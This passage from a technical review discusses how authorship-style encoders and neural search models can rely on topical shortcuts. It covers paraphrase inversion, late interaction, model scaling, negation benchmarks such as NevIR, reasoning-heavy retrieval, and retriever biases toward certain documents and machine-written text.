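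With 16 authors, each query then has one positive, 15 ordinary negatives and 32 extra negatives, which are vectors from the content model rather than documents it selected. Unlike the domain-adversarial network trained on fan fiction, this method needs no topic or domain labels.

According to Wang, the change raised accuracy on a collection of blogs from 0.3928 to 0.4469, a gain of 5.4 percentage points. The higher accuracy does not show that the style vectors lost their information about topic.

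The loss can also fall while the style vectors still encode topic. Suppose the content model represents gardening texts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and tax texts as (0, 1, 0, 0). A style model could represent them as (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every style vector would be at right angles to every content vector, yet the style vectors would still separate the texts perfectly by topic. Huertas-Tato and colleagues also expect some topic to remain, but their reason is that no content model is entirely free of style. A simple classifier trained to predict topic from the style vectors could measure how much remains in models trained with and without the extra negatives.

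### Learning what a paraphrase removes

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. Their training method needs no pairs of texts by the same author:

1. A language model paraphrases a Reddit post.
2. SBERT, which stays frozen, turns the original post into a vector that represents its meaning.
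3. A second network, the style encoder, turns the original post into another vector.
4. A small language model receives both vectors and the paraphrase, and learns to reproduce the original post word for word.

The loss for a post of $m$ tokens is

$$
L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}, P, v_{\text{meaning}}, v_{\text{style}})
$$

where $t_i$ is token number $i$ of the original, $P$ is the paraphrase, and $p$ is the probability that the small language model gives to the correct next token. The style encoder and the small language model learn together.

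If the original is "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" and the paraphrase is "We could not find the right care-giver for her", the paraphrase already supplies the subject matter, so the style vector lowers the loss mainly by encoding that the original was wordier and more formal.

The researchers call the resulting encoder LUSR. They compared it with models trained on authorship, using PAN verification data from five years and the two tests of style:

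| Model | Verification AUC | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.78 | 82% | 5% |
| Multilingual authorship network | 0.73 | 82% | 6% |
| CISR | 0.70 | 78% | 24% |
| StyleDistance | 0.73 | 85% | 30% |
| LUSR | 0.74 | 84% | 25% |

LUSR comes within 0.04 of LUAR in verification, although its training loss doesn't use information about which posts share an author. Some of LUAR's lead may come from topic, which helps on the PAN fan fiction. LUSR depends much less on content than LUAR does, but content still outweighs style in its results on three quarters of the STEL-or-Content items.

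The style vector may still pick up some content with this method. If the paraphrase drops a name or a figure and the meaning vector does not preserve it, the style encoder can lower the loss by recording it. Freezing SBERT was meant to keep meaning out of the style vector, and when Rivera Soto and colleagues let SBERT learn too, performance at detecting AI-written text dropped. With five examples of a language model's output, the score fell from 96 to 91 on a form of AUC that considers only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. This test does not measure how much topic the style vectors contain.

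Paraphrase inversion also doesn't train the encoder to favour an author's lasting habits. The style vector for an angry post full of capital letters must record the capitals, even if the author never writes that way again. Training on pairs of texts by the same author favours features that recur. Combining the two objectives might therefore work better than using either alone, at least if the texts in each pair are on distant topics.

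Miralles-González and colleagues use a related idea to score texts without training a new encoder. A language model first rewrites a text in a neutral style. The score then depends on how probable the original wording becomes when the model also has an example of the candidate author's style. They tried three rewriting instructions. Asking for neutral prose generally worked best for attribution. For verification, simply asking for a paraphrase worked about as well, while asking for an imitation of Shakespeare worked slightly worse.

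### Comparing many vectors instead of one average

Most of the retrievers described so far average a document's token vectors into one. Late interaction keeps the separate vectors. For each token in the query, the program finds the most similar token in the candidate, and it adds up these best similarities:

$$
s(q, c) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(q_i, c_j)
$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector of token $i$ in the query, $c_j$ is the vector of token $j$ in the candidate, and cos is cosine similarity.

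Late interaction preserves differences that averaging can hide. Suppose a query has the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). One candidate has the same two vectors, and another has (0.71, 0.71) twice. All three averages point in the same direction, so a model that compares averages gives both candidates a perfect score. Late interaction gives the first candidate 2 and the second 1.41.

Kulumba and colleagues compared the two rules on HALvest-Contrastive, their benchmark of academic passages. They also tried patches, each the average of a few neighbouring tokens. Every model used the same encoder, training data and form of contrastive loss. Recall@20 is the share of queries whose match is among the top 20 candidates. The last column gives accuracy on fan fiction from the 2019 PAN competition, where the models were tested without further training. Each model had to score a text by the query's author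 above one by someone else, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Comparison | Recall@20, four sentences | Recall@20, ten sentences | PAN 2019 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 0.121 | 0.246 | 0.520 |
| Every token | 0.485 | 0.740 | 0.719 |
| Patches of two tokens | 0.497 | 0.760 | 0.740 |
| Patches of three tokens | 0.495 | 0.765 | 0.724 |
| Patches of four tokens | 0.472 | 0.742 | 0.740 |

Wang's survey reports 0.121 for averaging and 0.497 for late interaction. Both figures are correct, but 0.497 is the result for the two-token patches, and comparing every token gives 0.485.

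Late interaction must be used in training to have its full effect. When Kulumba and colleagues trained a model with averages and used late interaction only for the test, recall on four-sentence passages rose from 0.121 to only 0.147.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because all the models also used the same temperature, 0.5. The researchers chose it to suit late interaction, whose scores are sums over many tokens. The cosine of two averages can't exceed 1, and at this temperature such small scores produce a weak training signal. Even if the positive scores 1 and all 256 negatives score 0, the positive gets only 2.8% of the softmax probability. A hard negative that scores 0.9 affects training only about six times as strongly as an easy one that scores 0, whereas at a temperature of 0.05 the ratio would be about 66 million.

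The averaging model was therefore trained with little of the emphasis on hard negatives that makes this loss useful against topical shortcuts. Kulumba and colleagues note that passage retrieval typically uses temperatures between 0.05 and 0.1. Training the averaging model in that range would show how much of the fourfold gain in recall comes from late interaction itself.

The PAN score of 0.740 needs similar caution, because some of it may come from topic. E5, a general model for comparing meaning, scored 0.628 on PAN with no authorship training, well above the trained averaging model, so general similarity between texts evidently helps on this test.

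Late interaction does not stop a model from using subject matter either. Of the two-token model's highly ranked wrong answers, 61% came from the query's discipline. Not all of them were completely wrong, because 11% to 12% of those in the top 20 shared at least one author with the query. The wrong answers had few words in common with the query (an overlap of about 0.086, against 0.073 for random passages), so the model seems to recognise something broader than vocabulary.

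The main practical drawback of late interaction is storage. For the largest HRS1 test split, a retriever that averages token vectors stores 34,370 candidate vectors. Late interaction could need 17.6 million with up to 512 tokens per document, or a quarter of that with four-token patches. Kulumba and colleagues found that the best patch size grew roughly with the square root of the text's length, from one token for their shortest passages to four for texts of 512 tokens.

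How a program handles long documents can also change which model scores best. *STEB* compared models on Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts. The multilingual authorship network came first when the program cut each text to a fixed length, but StyleDistance and CISR did best when it split the texts into chunks and averaged the chunks' vectors.

### Larger models

Agarwal and colleagues offer the clearest evidence on how model size affects results in a cross-genre test. They trained retrievers for SADIRI-v2 from five language models with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All five used the same distant-topic pairs and method of grouping similar authors.

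| Retriever | Parameters | HRS1, Success@8 | HRS1, Success@100 | HRS2, Success@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADIRI (RoBERTa-large) | 0.3 billion | 26.0% | 62.8% | 34.0% |
| SADIRI-v2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 27.5% | 67.3% | 30.6% |
| SADIRI-v2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 32.2% | 77.5% | 37.1% |
| SADIRI-v2 (Qwen3) | 4 billion | 32.7% | 78.7% | 46.2% |
| SADIRI-v2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 35.7% | 83.8% | 51.7% |
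| SADIRI-v2 (Mistral-Nemo) | 12 billion | 42.1% | 84.9% | 59.9% |

Success@8 on HRS1 rises by 14.6 points from the smallest SADIRI-v2 retriever to the largest. The last increase in size adds 6.4 of those points, but it also changes the model family. Within the Qwen3 family, the gain is 8.2 points on HRS1 and 21.1 on HRS2.

The comparison with the original SADIRI also involves changes in training. To save computation, Agarwal and colleagues trained the Qwen3 and Mistral models for one pass through the data instead of four, with 16 authors per batch instead of 74. They also adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model is twice the size of RoBERTa-large but scored 3.4 points lower on HRS2. The larger models might have gained more with the original training schedule.

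The new retriever and reranker together scored 48.3% on HRS1, 22.3 points above SADIRI. The retriever accounts for 16.1 of those points and the reranker for 6.2. On HRS2, the retriever accounts for 25.9 of the 34.4 points gained and the reranker for 8.5. These shares depend on the order in which the components were added, because the reranker worked on the stronger retriever's list. The original SADIRI finds a needle in its top 100 for only 62.8% of HRS1 queries, so the same reranker would have had fewer needles to move up in SADIRI's list.

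Training data still matter at 12 billion parameters, where changing only the reranker's negatives moved its HRS1 score by up to 13.5 points, nearly as much as the whole gain from increasing the retriever's size. The table doesn't show whether a large enough model could do without special training data, because every retriever in it learned from pairs chosen to weaken the topical shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues did not train a large retriever on random pairs for comparison.

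Other results in *STEB* also suggest that size alone is not enough. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general model for comparing meaning, scored 35.2 on authorship retrieval. RoBERTa-large scored 61.1 without any authorship training, and LUAR, with about 0.1 billion parameters, scored 77.6. Topic can help on those retrieval tests, so a large model that represents meaning well could have benefited from it.

Size is expensive, too. The 12-billion-parameter retriever is about 20 times slower to train than RoBERTa-large and about six times slower to use.

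### General-purpose models and memorised texts

*STEB* includes a small test of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.2 ranked the right author first for 59% of queries and in the top eight for 69%, compared with 83% and 95% for a version of LUAR. Memorised texts could have raised GPT-5.2's score but would not explain why it did worse than LUAR. Topic may have helped LUAR in this ordinary retrieval test, so the results are weak evidence about performance across genres.

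Gemma 4, which Kiefer and colleagues fine-tuned, could have scored high on CrossNews pairs of an article and a tweet partly because it had memorised who wrote some of the articles. The articles came from major newspapers, which normally print the journalist's name, and some may have been in Gemma's general training data. Articles published after that training ended would make a cleaner test.

Memory is a less likely explanation for Gemma's lead on the German stories, reviews and forum posts, because that lead disappeared with smaller training sets of equal-length texts. If Gemma had mainly remembered who wrote which text, having fewer training pairs should have mattered less. With the smaller sets, the multilingual authorship network did best on reviews and stories, and a classifier with hand-defined features did best on forum posts, although Gemma was not significantly behind.

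Agarwal and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier studies that prompted language models to compare Enron emails. Those emails have long been public and are probably in most models' training data. The commissioned texts in HRS are less likely to be in it. The HIATUS programme also prohibits using its data with closed models such as GPT, which makes leaks less likely but prevents researchers from testing many of the strongest models on HRS.

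The peer-review experiment by Desai and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. It involved a change of genre if the model compared reviews with the reviewers' published papers. Without web search, the model relied on memory from its training, probably of the reviewers' other work, since a copy of an anonymous review would not normally include a name. The experiment doesn't separate recognition of a reviewer's style from knowledge of who works on the subject.

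## Do models that search for relevant documents take the same shortcut?

Search models can make a related mistake, but topic plays a different role in search. A relevant document nearly always shares the query's topic, so using topic is a mistake only when the model treats it as sufficient. For example, if someone asks how to wash a curtain tie-back, a model that makes this mistake may put a page about making tie-backs at the top of the results, even though it doesn't answer the question.

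Random off-topic documents cannot expose this shortcut, because a model can reject them by topic alone. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) note that even the documents marked irrelevant in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, are related to the query, because a search engine retrieved them. Their analysis of one reranker suggests that it first matches identical terms and then, in later layers, related meanings. A passage on the right topic with the wrong answer could do well at both stages. More revealing tests keep the topic fixed and vary only what makes a passage relevant.

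### Passages that differ by a negation

Google Search once answered a query about seizures with a list of actions that its source had told readers not to take. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) cites this case as the motivation for its benchmark of 2,556 pairs of passages that are nearly identical except for a negation. In one pair, steel replaced nickel coinage everywhere except the United States and Canada according to one passage, and throughout the Americas according to the other.

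For each passage in a pair, crowd workers wrote one query that the other passage could not answer. They were not allowed to use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, so matching words hardly helps to identify the right one.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that responds only to topic will tend to rank the same passage first both times, which gets one query wrong and scores zero. A model with a general preference for one kind of passage scores zero for the same reason.

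van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models. These are the best scores of each type:

| Type of model | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever with one vector per text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Late interaction | 19.7% | 19.8% (same model) |
| Reranker | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Prompted language model | not tested | 77.3% |

Most of the 2023 retrievers scored between 5% and 10%, far below guessing. Three people who tried ten pairs each made no mistakes. *Rank1* (2025) describes a reranker that reasons in words before it scores a passage, and its largest version reached 70.1%. The highest score, 77.3%, came from OpenAI's o3-mini. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the best score today may be higher.

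NevIR compares only two passages at a time. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, placed the pairs among the other results of a realistic search that combined three retrievers. On average, the right passage ranked 4.0 and its near-twin 4.2. The search was therefore good at finding the topic, but it ranked the right passage higher for only 52.3% of queries and got both queries right for 10.8% of pairs.

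Reranking the top 20 with Qwen3-14B, a general language model, raised these figures to 77.4% and 59.0%. The model graded each passage separately from 0 to 4. When it gave the two passages different grades, it was right 92% of the time. But for about a fifth of all queries, it gave both passages the top grade, which was defined as explicitly satisfying the query. Ties at any grade accounted for 61% of the remaining failures.

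In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a larger set of 63,372 document pairs by having a language model reverse one claim in each document. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two neural retrievers did so in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and gave the two versions almost identical scores. Both versions count as relevant in this benchmark, so having no preference is not an error, but the result shows how little a reversed claim changes a neural retriever's score. BM25 probably separates the versions because the edit removes words that match the query. It is unlikely to be handling negation, since TF-IDF, a similar word-matching method, scored 2% on NevIR.

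### Questions that need reasoning

*BRIGHT*, a 2025 benchmark by Su, Yen and colleagues, has 1,384 queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how the part based on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange was built. The relevant passages came from web pages that good answers linked to. To find irrelevant passages, annotators searched Google for pages on the same topic that did not meet the asker's precise need.

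The usual measure is nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top:

$$
\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}
$$

Here $g_r$ is the relevance of the document at rank $r$, and $I$ is the same sum for a perfect ranking. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document is first and 0.5 when it is third. Papers usually report scores multiplied by 100.

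When BRIGHT came out, a retriever that led a general leaderboard with 59.0 scored 18.3 on it. Recent papers report these averages for retrievers:

| Retriever | Query | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Original | 14.0 |
| BM25 | Original | 14.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Original | 24.4 |
| DIVER | Original | 28.9 |
| DIVER | Expanded by GPT-4 | 32.1 |
| AURA | Original, with reasoning inside the retriever | 34.7 |

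The first score is from *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), the next three are from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), and the last two are from *Learning When to Think* (2026). Small differences between papers may reflect their set-ups. Full systems can score higher because they can also rerank the results. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports that the best entry on the public leaderboard at the end of August 2025 scored about 46.

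Using a reranker does not by itself solve the problem. In *DecisionRank* (2026), Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 55.6 on BEIR, a collection of ordinary search tasks, and 27.2 on BRIGHT.

BRIGHT's low scores are only partly evidence of the topical shortcut, because its average combines two kinds of difficulty. In the Stack Exchange part, a model can fail by choosing a page that is on topic but unhelpful. In the mathematics part, a model must find problems that use the same theorem, and two such problems may have little visible subject matter in common. A model that matches by topic then misses correct answers because they look unrelated, much as it does on the HIATUS collections.

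### A required relation between sentences

In *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026), the retriever starts from a sentence in a computer science paper and has to find sentences that offer an approach to a stated problem (Address), a more general formulation (Broaden) or a concrete instance (Specify). Sharon and Hope collected about three million examples by looking for consecutive sentences joined by a phrase such as "To address this issue". They used the first sentence as the query and the second as the answer, and removed the joining phrase because it would reveal the relation.

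All three tasks use the same pool of 404,371 test sentences, so a correct answer for one task can be on topic but wrong for another. Telling three instruction-following retrievers which relation to look for changed their scores by less than three points, up or down. Training a separate retriever for each relation helped much more.

That improvement could have come from a shortcut. For example, a retriever might learn to recognise sentences that sound like a method, then pick the one closest in topic to the query. Sharon and Hope tested this by removing from the pool every sentence that was not an answer of the requested type, so that recognising the type would no longer help. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks multiplied by 100, for the best retriever before and after this training.

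| Relation | Full pool, before | Full pool, after | Right type only, before | Right type only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | 26.7 | 46.7 | 35.4 | 57.5 |
| Address | 10.2 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 48.1 |
| Broaden | 17.3 | 27.3 | 46.9 | 61.7 |

Training still added 15 to 22 points, so recognising the type cannot explain the whole gain. Two further checks suggest that the retriever did not just become better at judging topical closeness in scientific writing. Its top results shared fewer words with the query than before training, and training on one relation helped much less with another. Training on Specify improved the Specify score by 75%, while training on Address improved it by only 13%. However, the queries for the two tasks also differ, so some of the specialisation may come from learning what kind of query to expect.

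### Preferences for kinds of document

Search models can also learn to favour certain documents regardless of the query. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) showed this first with an artificial signal. They added a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and to 10% of the others, which they had matched for topic and length. In the test, the tag carried no information about relevance, but the trained retrievers still had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked it. BM25 did not, and neither did retrievers trained with the tag on half of each group.

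They then studied three widely used retrievers. A simple classifier that saw only a document's vector could often tell whether annotators had marked the document relevant to any query. The retrievers generally had more trouble finding relevant documents that the classifier had rated as unlikely to be relevant. A comparison of matched documents gave the same result, though the evidence from real collections remains correlational. The favoured documents tended to be self-contained explanations of mainstream subjects. Practical step-by-step guides, fragments and documents on niche technical subjects did worse.

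In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested five retrievers trained on relevance labels. On all 14 test datasets, each retriever favoured machine-written passages over human-written ones with the same meaning, although some of the 70 differences were too small to be statistically significant. Three other retrievers, not previously trained on such labels, shifted towards machine-written text after training on MS MARCO.

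Their explanation applies to any feature that separates positives from negatives. Contrastive training pushes a document's score towards the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and to a first approximation this score splits into two parts:

$$
s(q,d) \approx s_{\text{meaning}}(q, M_d) + s_{\text{surface}}(q, A_d)
$$

Here $M_d$ is the meaning of document $d$, and $A_d$ stands for its surface features, such as fluency. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text is also more predictable, so a retriever that learns to reward predictability will favour it. Predictability alone correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03 for its inverse, perplexity), so other features probably contribute.

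These biases concern a document's type and source, not whether it shares the query's topic, so they are not topical shortcuts. But they arise in the same way, and a remedy for one kind of bias can make the other worse. If 60% of positives and 40% of negatives are fluent, fluency adds about 0.8 to a document's score. If 95% of positives and 2% of random negatives share the query's topic, sharing it adds 6.8. With hard negatives, 90% of which share the topic, sharing it adds only 0.75, slightly less than fluency does.

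An experiment by Huang, Bi and colleagues fits this account. They measured the difference between the shares of human-written and machine-written text in the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks. The average difference was −0.023, a slight preference for machine-written text, when the negatives were other queries' positives. It was −0.097 when they added one hard negative per query from the collection, and −0.109 when they used only hard negatives. But the hard negatives also made the retrievers better at finding relevant passages, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of their difficulty from the effect of their source.

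### Which authorship remedies carry over

Hard negatives on the query's topic suit search well, and developers already use them widely. The main risk is still that some of them are relevant passages nobody has labelled. In a human evaluation of RATIO, the trained retriever's top ten contained a useful sentence other than the labelled answer for 65% of queries. An automatic test counts these sentences as mistakes, and using them as negatives would train the model to reject them.

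Hard negatives also have to be combined with easier ones. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker based on decision trees using only the two near-identical passages for each query. It preferred the right passage slightly more often than the combined retrievers did (56.6% against 52.3%), but its average rank for that passage was 92, compared with 4 for the retrievers. It had not been trained to place either passage above unrelated ones. This differs from the reversed shortcut in authorship rerankers, where training rewarded a model for rejecting the query's topic. Adding eight other passages per query brought the average rank to 3.6, with a preference rate of 54.5%. Bian and colleagues also changed the labels, so the extra passages may not explain all of the improvement.

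van den Elsen and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained ordinary search models on NevIR. One reranker rose from 34.9% to 71.3% on NevIR but had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.16 on MS MARCO. Choosing the stopping point by performance on both tests gave 71.6% and 0.30.

Topically distant positives are generally unsuitable for training search models, because they would teach a model to ignore topical evidence that it nearly always needs. The likely exceptions are tasks such as BRIGHT's theorem problems, where a relevant document can look unrelated to the query. Masking the topic words would do similar harm, since searchers usually rely on those words to state what they want. Both conclusions are inferred from what relevance means, not from an experiment.

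Search researchers were also early to fill batches by topic. In *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling*, Hofstätter, Lin and colleagues (2021) grouped the training queries by topic before training and filled each batch from one group, so that passages for the other queries in the batch served as negatives on a similar topic. Fincke and Boschee later built their authorship batches in a comparable way, but regrouped the documents after every pass as the model changed. Search developers now commonly combine negatives from the batch with hard ones from the collection, and recent work on BRIGHT adds reasoning about the query. Topic-aware batches did not prevent other biases. The 2021 retriever, TAS-B, is one of the five that favoured machine-written text on every dataset.

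### Training across domains

Evidence that broader training reduces the fault is limited. The nearest test of transfer uses NevIR and ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips. van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of model on each benchmark and tested them on the other. Only the reranker MonoT5-base improved on the benchmark it had not trained on. The researchers credit its size and its joint reading of query and document. But a language model about 30 times larger, which also read the query and documents together, did not transfer, so size is an unlikely reason. Training on both benchmarks gave the best or nearly the best results on each.

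*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* varies its training data more narrowly, by balancing different types of negation, which led to faster learning on NevIR. Neither study varied the number of subject domains, so neither shows whether training across domains stops a model from ranking an on-topic passage above the one that answers the query.

Training on varied collections could plausibly weaken some document preferences, since annotators in different fields favour different kinds of text. The general-purpose retrievers that Huang, Bi and colleagues tested had mixed preferences, with some favouring human-written text, but they differed from the other retrievers in more than the variety of their training data. Varied training also does not guarantee weaker preferences, as Valentini and colleagues found a general preference for certain documents in multiple retrievers,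 including one trained on a mixture of search, classification and clustering tasks.
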